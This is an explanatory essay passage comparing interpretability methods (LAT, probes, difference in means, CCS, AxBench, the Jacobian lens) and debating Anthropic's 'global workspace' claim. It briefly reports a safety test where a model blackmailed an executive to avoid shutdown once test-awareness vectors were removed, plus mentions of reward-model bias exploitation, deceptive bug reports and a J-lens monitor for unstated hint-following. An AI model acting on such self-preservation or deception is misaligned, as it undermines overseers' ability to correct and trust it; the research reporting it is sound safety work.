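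The reading method is called linear artificial tomography (LAT), after brain scanning. To find a direction for honesty, a researcher instructs the model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another, saves the activations from both, and subtracts one set from the other. The researcher repeats this for many pairs, runs principal component analysis on the differences, and uses the first component as the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

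Zou and colleagues compared several control methods on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models. The table shows the percentage of questions that two Llama 2 chat models each answered correctly.

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| A variant of Activation Addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
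| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The reading vector was only slightly better than the older method on the smaller model. Most of the improvement came from the contrast vector, which is close to repeating Activation Addition for every question. This method runs the model on the question with an instruction to be truthful and again with an instruction to be untruthful, then adds the difference in activations. This takes over three times as much computation as an ordinary run. LoRRA avoids the extra computation by training the model to produce similar activations by itself. These are real additions to the method, and they are more specific than the claim to a new area.

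The paper also proposed testing whether a direction predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behavior, whether removing it harms performance, and whether putting it back restores performance. Zou and colleagues ran the first three tests on directions for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is. The direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, predicted utility most accurately but had almost no effect on the model's behavior. The difference between the two class means did best overall.

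### When two names mean one direction

A direction that is good for reading may be bad for steering. Suppose, for example, that honest answers have an average activation of (2, 1) and dishonest ones (0, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0).

Within each class, the activations vary around these averages. Suppose both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so when one entry is unusually high, the other tends to be high too. A linear discriminant, a standard classifier from statistics, takes this into account by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

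Σ⁻¹ (2, 0) = (2.67, −1.33), where Σ⁻¹ has rows (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33).

The second entry has the same average in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about honesty, but it is useful for reading because it helps cancel noise in the first. For example, the activation (1.2, 3) has a first entry closer to the honest average, so the difference in means labels it honest. But its second entry is unusually high, which suggests that noise has also raised the first. The discriminant accounts for this and labels the activation dishonest. If the noise follows a bell curve, the discriminant mislabels about 12% of activations and the difference in means about 16%.

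For steering, the difference in means is the better choice here. Adding (2, 0) to the average dishonest activation, (0, 1), gives the average honest one, (2, 1). Steering along the discriminant instead means adding (2, −1) to get the same change in the first entry, which gives (2, 0). This also lowers the second entry from 1 to 0, even though that entry is unrelated to honesty. In a real model, where activations have thousands of entries, many such unwanted changes could add up.

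The two directions coincide only in special cases, such as when the entries are uncorrelated and equally noisy, or when the difference in means lies along one of the noise's principal directions. With the same noise, for example, a difference of (2, 2) would become (1.33, 1.33), which points the same way. Logistic regression approaches the discriminant's direction when both classes have the same bell-shaped noise and there is enough data.

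LAT is often much closer to the difference in means. Suppose two honest–dishonest pairs give the differences (2.1, 0.1) and (1.9, −0.1). Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average, (2, 0), which would remove the direction the researcher wants. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. The second difference becomes (−1.9, 0.1), the new average is (0.1, 0.1), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The first principal component is (1, 0), the same direction as the difference in means.

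| Name | How it finds the direction | Relation to the difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | Subtracts one activation from another | The same, with one example per class |
| Contrastive activation addition | Subtracts one average from another | Identical |
| LAT | Finds the main component of paired differences | The same direction if the pairs differ only in the concept |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier | The same direction only in special cases |

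Methods that find the same direction can still apply it differently. For example, Activation Addition changes the activations at only some token positions, while other methods change them at every position.

### Belinkov, Greenblatt and Zou

Yonatan Belinkov's complaint, mentioned in an earlier section, was about Zou's paper. He called the work important but said it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, his objection covered both direct precedents and improved baselines.

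The paper's references partly support him. Zou and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 review of probing and a 2021 study that removed probe directions from a language model. But they describe earlier work on locating concepts as mostly about vision and then move on to recent work on large language models, skipping much of the research on language from 2016 onward. In 2019, for instance, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues identified and controlled important neurons in translation models. Their work also combined reading with control, though it used neurons instead of directions.

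In *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected instead that the paper hadn't shown that its method added much value beyond linear probes, which were already extremely well known. He thought the paper's own experiment on utility showed that an ordinary classifier was just as good for reading, and he wanted the control results compared with ordinary fine-tuning. He still considered the framing useful and possibly an improvement on earlier work. He also credited the paper with presenting reading and control as one method, in which each can be used to check the other.

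He also questioned what an honesty vector represents. It might track whether the text so far contains lies, and adding it might only make the model act as if it had already been lying and continue the pattern, as it might after a prompt full of false answers. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is about to lie needs a vector that tracks that instead, and a successful steering experiment doesn't show which property the vector tracks.

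In a separate forum discussion, another researcher described LAT as ordinary probe training with a particular kind of data and a slightly more elaborate objective. Zou agreed that probes belong under representation reading but thought equating the two was too simple. He replied that LAT often needs no labels, and that ordinary probes often generalize poorly and are ineffective for controlling a model. The other researcher accepted this and suggested "unsupervised probing" as a clearer name than "representation engineering" or "LAT".

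The first part of Zou's reply needs qualifying, because someone who tells a model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other already knows which activation is which. Greenblatt pointed out that even when the examples are unlabeled, somebody still has to build a dataset that varies mainly in the right concept. Principal component analysis also finds a line but doesn't determine which end means "true". In one TruthfulQA experiment, Zou and colleagues used 25 validation examples to identify the "true" end and choose the best layer.

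The experiment on utility supports the second part well, but it also favored the difference in means over LAT. Greenblatt assumed this simpler method was already well known as a way to build a classifier, though he didn't know whether anyone had used it for both reading and control. One of the researchers behind the experiment later wrote that the result had received too little attention and might have deserved its own paper. The result was arguably more useful than LAT itself, since it showed which simple method to use.

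### Contrast-consistent search

LAT was also not the first method to find a concept without labels. Greenblatt gives earlier credit to contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A linear probe gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training reduces

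(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when the probe is confident about one of them. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS, like LAT, can be criticized as contrastive probing under another name. The forum report *How well do truth probes generalise?* accurately treats both as probing algorithms, but CCS's training objective was new. Probes normally learn from correct answers, while CCS uses only the logical relation between two opposite answers.

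Properties other than truth can also satisfy that relation. Suppose every question also mentions which answer Alice prefers. A probe that detects agreement with Alice would give 1 to one statement and 0 to the other, so it would satisfy the formula perfectly. CCS therefore has the same weakness that Greenblatt described in LAT, because what it finds depends on what varies between the paired statements. Zou and colleagues reported that LAT was far more accurate than CCS on common benchmarks with one model, DeBERTa. That result was new, although the idea of finding a concept without labels was already established.

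### The comparison missing in 2023

Greenblatt had asked for a comparison with established methods, and *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) provided one. It tests how well methods detect and steer 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each concept comes with 144 training examples, written by a language model, and about 72 for testing detection.

In the detection test, each method scores passages for how strongly they express the concept. Its result is the probability that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while the method steers it toward including the concept. Five answers are used to choose the steering strength and the other five to evaluate it. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following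 the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the answer's score 0.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model to detect or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
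| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one class average from the other | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best fits the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
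| PCA | Finds the main component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to produce the desired text | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Counts the words in the passage | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Attributes a classifier's output to each word | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradient | A simpler form of the same attribution | 0.246 | – |

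The results on reading favor Greenblatt, because the linear probe and the difference in means were about equally good and both were much better than LAT. Zou was right that ordinary probes do badly at control, but LAT was only slightly better than the probe and about half as good as the difference in means.

The test probably underrates LAT. *AxBench* forms its pairs at random, so about half of them contain two examples from the same class, and the difference between those examples doesn't reflect the concept. Zou and colleagues had recommended pairs that differ only in the concept. The detection test also seems fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model.

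On *AxBench*, prompting beat every steering method, and its lead was larger on the larger model. The benchmark mostly tests specific topics, which a model trained to follow instructions should be good at including when asked. The result is therefore relevant to getting a chatbot to mention a topic, but less relevant to making it honest. Zou and colleagues had found that telling a model to be truthful didn't improve its TruthfulQA score, while steering did.

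The low SAE scores may partly reflect poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled SAE features by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering with SAE features came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark but remained behind prompting. They call this a partial rebuttal. They tested only the 50 best feature-tag matches, after removing features that seemed unlikely to steer well, rather than the original 500 concepts. They also describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Using labeled data to pick the right probe makes the method much closer to the ordinary probes that SAEs were supposed to improve on.

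### More models and a "novel paradigm"

Most steering papers report results for only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and DoLa on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Function vectors use selected attention heads to make a model carry out a task without examples. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The study didn't test Activation Addition or LAT, so it doesn't show whether those are reliable. It is still a reason to doubt any steering result from one or two models, including the TruthfulQA scores above, which come from a single family.

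The survey by Wehner and colleagues covers more than 130 papers and is more favorable to steering. Steering controlled behavior better than prompting in 18 papers and worse in 7. It did better than fine-tuning in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a steering method, which biases the results. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to spend as long on the prompt they compare it with. *AxBench* is one of the 7 papers in which prompting did better.

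The survey's comparison of ways to find a direction is more useful, because the methods are closely related and take similar effort. The difference in means did best in 6 of 7 studies, and the linear probe usually came second. This agrees with Zou's experiment on utility, which isn't among the seven.

The abstract of Wehner and colleagues' 2025 survey describes representation engineering as "a novel paradigm" for controlling language models. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the survey with a Survey Certification, but the journal doesn't require novelty, so this doesn't endorse the phrase. The survey's section on image models describes edits from 2016 and 2017 that work in much the same way. The phrase is therefore easier to defend for language models than for neural networks in general, although Subramani had published steering vectors for language models three years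 before the survey.

The meaning of "representation engineering" has also shifted. Zou and colleagues' 2023 definition included reading and control, and Zou agreed that probes belonged within it. In 2025, Wehner and colleagues defined it as manipulating representations to control behavior, and discussed probing as a separate method that can supply the direction. A lie detector built from a reading vector would therefore count as representation engineering under the first definition but not the second.

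## The Jacobian lens and the claim of a global workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as a refinement of the familiar logit lens. Steering a model requires the researcher to choose a concept first. The J-lens instead starts from an activation and lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later in the text. The term "global workspace" comes from neuroscience, where it names a theory about which information in the brain becomes conscious. The method is a small step from earlier ones, but applying this concept to language models is a much larger claim.

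### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The layers of a language model share a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output step multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to score every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the same step at a middle layer to show which token the model would produce if the remaining layers changed nothing.

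The logit lens relies on each direction in the residual stream meaning the same thing at the layer being read as it does at the output. This is almost true near the end of the network but often false earlier, because later layers can move information from one direction to another. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the output step uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". If the entries at a middle layer are (1, 3), the logit lens gives "ant". But if the remaining layers swap the two entries, the model will output "spider".

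The J-lens corrects for this by measuring how the later layers respond to small changes. If we increase each middle-layer entry slightly and record how much each final entry changes, we get a table of four derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix. The values differ between prompts. One prompt might give the rows (0.2, 1.1) and (0.9, −0.1), and another (−0.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.1). Their average has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two entries. Multiplying (1, 3) by it gives (3, 1), and the output step now gives "spider".

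In general,

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W_U* norm(*Jh*)),

where *h* is the activation at the middle layer, *W_U* is the output matrix, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and they count effects on later positions as well as the current one. A single prompt's derivatives partly reflect what the model is doing with a concept in that context, and averaging leaves its general tendency to say the word.

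Replacing *J* with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns this formula into the logit lens. The older method is therefore a special case of the new one, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

### The tuned lens and averaged Jacobians

The idea of correcting each layer with its own matrix comes from the tuned lens of 2023, which trains the matrix and an offset to match the model's final predictions. Averaging Jacobians comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who found in the same year that an average over a handful of examples approximates how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. For example, their matrix for "plays the instrument" turns the representation of Miles Davis into "trumpet". Gurnee and colleagues credit all three sources and also cite attribution patching, which uses derivatives for one prompt at a time.

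A trained matrix and an average derivative can give different answers. Suppose one entry at a middle layer is 1 when the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds "eight" whenever that entry is above 0.5. A matrix trained on the final output maps the entry to "eight", so it shows "eight" before the later layer has added it. The derivative for "eight" is zero, because raising the entry from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change whether it is above 0.5. The J-lens therefore shows only "spider", which the later layers carry forward. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) explains this in general terms. A tiny change doesn't set off further processing, so the derivative reflects what the activation contains now.

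Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with both older lenses, the logit lens and the tuned lens. They used six kinds of prompt in which the model must work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was best at recovering this word on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last, usually showing the model's output instead of the intermediate word. J-lens directions also had larger causal effects. On two-step questions, removing them changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the directions from either older lens.

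The J-lens beat both baselines with as few as ten prompts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word through most of the network, but it wasn't designed for that. Nanda attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to counting later positions, since versions that count only the current position are only slightly better than the logit lens. The choice of which outputs to consider may therefore matter more than the correction for changing coordinates.

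### J-space is not a subspace

Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that raises that token's score. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so these vectors overlap, and together they can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. Finding those weights is a sparse coding problem with a dictionary fixed in advance.

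Despite its name, J-space is not a subspace, because it doesn't always contain the sum of two of its members. Suppose the limit is one vector, and the available vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). J-space is then three rays from the origin. It contains (2, 0) and (0, 3) but not their sum, (2, 3).

The team found that a small part of each activation has unusual effects, though it shares its dimensions with everything else. This part is the point in J-space nearest to the activation, and it never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors did. Some forum readers assumed at first that J-space was a subspace, which would have been a more surprising discovery because it would mean that the model keeps the information it can report in separate dimensions.

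### What happened when the team changed J-space

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the simplest one, the team asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When the team swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations, the model said "Rugby".

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. While the model processed the question, they added the J-lens vector for one concept, such as "lightning". The model named the added concept in most trials, and adding "lightning" didn't make it say the word elsewhere in its answer.

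These two results are less surprising than they sound, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The experiments on unstated steps are better evidence. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps changed the answer as intended in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

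Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. A simpler explanation would be that the vector for "ant" contains a little of the vector for "6", so the swap inserts the answer directly. In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The team also tested whether J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They used the difference in means instead of the J-lens to find a direction for each concept, then split it into the part in J-space and the rest. The table shows how often swapping each part worked. A swap counted as a success in the first test if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and in the second if the answer to a two-step question changed as intended.

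| What the team swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the direction | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. This is the paper's strongest finding, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. It is also a reason to be careful with the difference in means, since most of the direction that method finds may have little to do with how the model uses the concept.

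Finally, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so as to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output. At full strength, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Scores for translation, summarizing and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

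One of these removals directly affects safety testing. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown, it never did so in 180 runs. After the team removed vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda thinks this result is less reliable than the others because the removal may just have stopped the model from writing such words, and what a model writes affects what it does next.

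### What the logit lens also shows

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, though somewhat less reliably. Their side-by-side examples show where the difference matters.

| Example | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| A question whose answer goes through "Mars" to "red" | Finds both in later layers | Finds both, and "color" earlier |
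| The opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | Finds English "big" or "large" | Finds these, and "Chinese" one layer earlier |
| 3² − 2, worked out while copying a sentence | Finds "nine", then "seven" | Finds both, and "arithmetic" earlier |
| A fluorescent protein's sequence; a face drawn in text characters | Mostly noise | Finds relevant words |
| A model trained to exploit biases in reward models | Finds neither "reward" nor "bias" | Finds both |

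A tool from 2020 could already show the unstated steps in the first three rows. Gurnee and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens to find the intermediate item in multi-step questions, then patched activations along the corresponding directions to redirect the answer. Wendler and colleagues had also found English-like intermediate steps in a model working in other languages. The finding that models represent unstated steps therefore predates the J-lens. The tests that separate J-space from the rest of a concept's representation are new, and so are the readings in the last two rows.

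A forum reader complained that *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the blog post Anthropic published with the paper, didn't mention the logit lens and so made the J-lens look like a bigger leap than it was. The paper does cite the logit lens, but more people probably read the post than the paper.

### How close an ordinary probe comes

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it has none for words like "photosynthesis" that the model splits into several tokens. To cover such words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens", described in an appendix. Claude wrote passages for each of about 12,700 words, stopping just before the word would appear. The team then computed a linear discriminant for each word from the model's activations at the end of those passages (the difference in means times the inverse covariance, as in the honesty example in the previous section).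 Each discriminant is a linear probe for whether the model is about to say the word.

They also explain why such a probe should resemble a J-lens vector. By a result called Stein's lemma, if *x* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then for any smooth function *g*,

average of *g*′(*x*) = average of *g*(*x*)(*x* − *μ*) / *σ*².

For example, take *μ* = 0, *σ*² = 1 and *g*(*x*) = *x*³. The left side is the average of 3*x*², which is 3. The right side is the average of *x*⁴, which is also 3. Now let *x* be an activation and *g* the probability that the model outputs a particular word. The left side is then roughly the J-lens vector, and the right side is the probe.

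Under these assumptions, the two names would describe the same direction. But real activations don't follow a bell curve, and the probability also depends on other activations. The spider example shows how the two can differ. Its entry is always 0 or 1, so the slope for "eight" is zero everywhere the data lie, but a probe would still find the correlation.

The J-lens and the probe did about equally well on single-token concepts. On one set of questions, the probe was slightly worse at reading and slightly better at swapping, and on another set the reverse was true. The probe kept working on longer words, where the J-lens got much worse. Like the tuned lens, the probe sometimes skipped to the answer. The clearest practical advantage of the J-lens over this probe is that it covers the whole vocabulary at once, while the probe needs a few hundred passages for each word.

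### The workspace as a separate claim

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues apply the theory to language models only in the sense of "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for reasoning, report and control of behavior. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They argue that J-space has five properties of a workspace.

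| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Swap the sport that the model has chosen | It names the new one |
| Directed modulation | Tell the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" tops the J-lens |
| Internal reasoning | Swap an unstated step | The answer changes as intended in 70% of trials |
| Flexible generalization | Make the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in questions about capitals, languages and so on | The new answer is right in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
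| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | It names the wrong language but continues in fluent Spanish |

The fourth property has the weakest support. Swaps mostly worked for countries but often failed for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside J-space or represents them in a way the lens can't detect.

The fifth is striking, but the team's account of it is partly circular. They expected J-space to matter for "flexible" tasks and not for "automatic" ones. They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need J-space, and admit they can't predict which tasks will need it. If they use the results to decide which tasks are automatic, no result can contradict the theory. Some of the sorting isn't obvious, either. They list one-step factual recall as automatic, but removing J-space hurt performance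 on a set of trivia questions. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, describes the Spanish result more cautiously as two routes for using the same fact, and warns that it would be premature to call one of them conscious.

Nanda's review is a natural test of what the workspace concept adds, because he restates the main finding without that concept. He separates four claims: that models keep intermediate results in a "cognitive space", that the J-lens is a good way to find it, that the lens is useful in practice, and that the space is like a global workspace. He accepts the first two, is somewhat persuaded of the third, and gives no strong opinion on the fourth, which he finds the least interesting. He calls the space a "working memory", and a reader given that term would still expect the results on unstated steps, and probably the results on report.

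The workspace concept also predicts an effect called ignition. In the brain, when a stimulus is barely strong enough to notice, activity tends to jump to one of two states instead of settling in between. To look for this, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activations varied with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped to a state matching one country or the other.

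This is a real prediction, but it doesn't support only the workspace theory. The jump appeared in the whole activation, not just its J-space part, although it developed somewhat sooner in J-space. As the paper acknowledges, Janiak and colleagues had already found such sharp boundaries in middle layers.

The concept also led the team to try a new way of training. If models reason with representations of what they could say, then training a model to say something when asked should affect its reasoning when nobody asks. The team interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the J-lens vectors for ethical words raised it to 0.22. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions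 to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23.

That is evidence of conceptual novelty, since the team's description of the model led them to run an experiment. Nanda liked the method but thought other theories of how language models work could have motivated it just as well.

### Parallels and limits from neuroscience

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. Both helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, so they are unusually well qualified to judge the comparison, but they also have a stake in the theory's success. They see several parallels between J-space and a global workspace: the model can report its contents, its capacity is limited, it connects widely to the rest of the network, and it plays a role in deliberate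 but not routine processing.

They also describe several differences:

- J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 may be aspects of a single idea. In a later test with lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.
- The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-distance connections, while J-space uses the same units as everything else.
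- Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace. A language model processes each token in one pass through its layers, although its output becomes part of its next input.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it has is probably very different from ours.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's collection of invited responses, also includes one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense of global workspace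 theory, connecting specialized modules.

They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, they note that the paper doesn't show that the rest of the model consists of modules. They also give an alternative explanation for the wide influence of J-lens vectors. The lens is likely to select directions with large effects, so those directions could be influential for unrelated reasons. Their influence would then be weak evidence that they belong to one system.

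The distinction Butlin and colleagues draw shows how the term "global workspace" could become a jingle, though they don't object to it themselves. A reader who knows the neuroscience may take the term to mean the third claim, when the evidence is strongest for the first.

### Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the whole approach in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He calls J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and argues that none of the paper's controls can help, because they all rely on a method that focuses on representations a model can put into words. In his view, if we identify conscious contents by whether a system can report them, we can never discover conscious contents that it can't report, or reports without consciousness. The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarizes the charge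 as "unfalsifiable and trivial".

One could reply that this would also rule out accepted scientific identities. No experiment can separate water from H₂O, but the claim that they are the same could have failed if H₂O had lacked water's properties. This reply works only if we can list the properties of consciousness in advance, and people disagree about whether the five in the paper are enough.

Hoel's objection is strong against anyone who uses the J-lens to measure consciousness, but weaker against the paper's claims about function. The team selected J-lens vectors for their effect on words, but that choice didn't guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" would change which language the model named but leave its writing in Spanish.

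### Replication on another model

Before the paper came out, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce its results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports that they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed. The multilingual and typo tests worked. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the division into groups of layers was less clear than in Claude. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

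The result for two-step facts is the most important. On Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unstated step. So "France" may work partly because its vector resembles that of "Paris", a simpler explanation that the Claude experiments had ruled out. Nanda suspects that the test couldn't separate the two explanations because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the best evidence for unstated steps in J-space comes from Anthropic's own models.

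The group that did the replication also found something new. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The group chose the prompts by hand and calls the result preliminary. Still, it is a good sign for the method that outsiders used it to find something its inventors hadn't reported.

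A reader's comment under Nanda's review describes a stricter test of usefulness. The reader gave a smaller Qwen model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and used the J-lens to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, while a classifier that only weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance as meaningful. The test covered only one small model and one behavior, but a monitoring tool has to beat this kind of text-only baseline.

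### Invited public review

Anthropic published the three commentaries alongside the paper and describes them as independent perspectives. The company chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. At a conference, by contrast, the organizers assign the reviewers and can reject a paper.

The invited reviewers had more influence on the experiments than most conference reviewers do. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, in May and June 2026. In their first draft, they complained that nobody had demonstrated ignition, and the team then added the experiment with blended countries. The team also added tests of how many ideas J-space can hold and whether holding one concept in mind interferes with arithmetic. At the neuroscientists' suggestion, the team adapted a test in which people must avoid an obvious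 response. When a concept was removed from the early part of J-space, the model could still name the concept but was about five times as likely to fail when told to avoid it.

Readers can also follow much of this process. Dehaene and Naccache marked the passages they wrote after seeing new results, and Dehaene disclosed that Claude Opus 4.8 had helped with the first draft. Nanda signed a review that includes failed replications. By contrast, the SHAP paper's three reviewers were anonymous, so nobody can ask them why they didn't discuss its closest predecessors.

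Reviewers may be gentler when the authors invite them and they sign their reviews. All three commentaries are favorable overall, and Hoel's objection came from outside this group. The choice of experts also determined which questions got the most attention. Two of the commentaries are mainly about consciousness, and only Nanda's examines the J-lens in detail as an interpretability method. He compares it with the older lenses but doesn't discuss the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, which an anonymous reviewer from computational linguistics might well have raised.

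The paper's acknowledgments list 23 people, in addition to Anthropic's own staff, who gave feedback on earlier versions. Seven of them wrote the published commentaries. The collection doesn't include the other 16 people's views, so readers can't tell whether those views were equally favorable.

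## What renaming does to cumulative progress and research taste

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in a paper that also compared it with two older lenses, so readers could immediately see what the change had gained. In some of the earlier cases, it took years for readers to be able to see this.

| Older name | Newer name | What changed technically | Did the authors run the older method? | Wait for a direct comparison |
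|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value explanations | SHAP | New weights for LIME's regression, and a different value function | Yes, on two decision trees | None |
| Interchange intervention, causal mediation | Activation patching | Nothing in the basic step | Nothing to compare | None needed |
| Entanglement, distributed coding | Superposition | A prediction about when features overlap | No, since it is a hypothesis and not a method | Six years to a test against a rival explanation |
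| Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder features | A trained encoder, applied to a transformer's activations | No, mostly neurons and principal components | Until 2025, against probes |
| Linear probes, difference in means | Representation engineering | Principal components of paired differences, used for both reading and steering | In part | Until 2025 |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | Jacobian lens | An average derivative applied before the output step | Yes, both | None |

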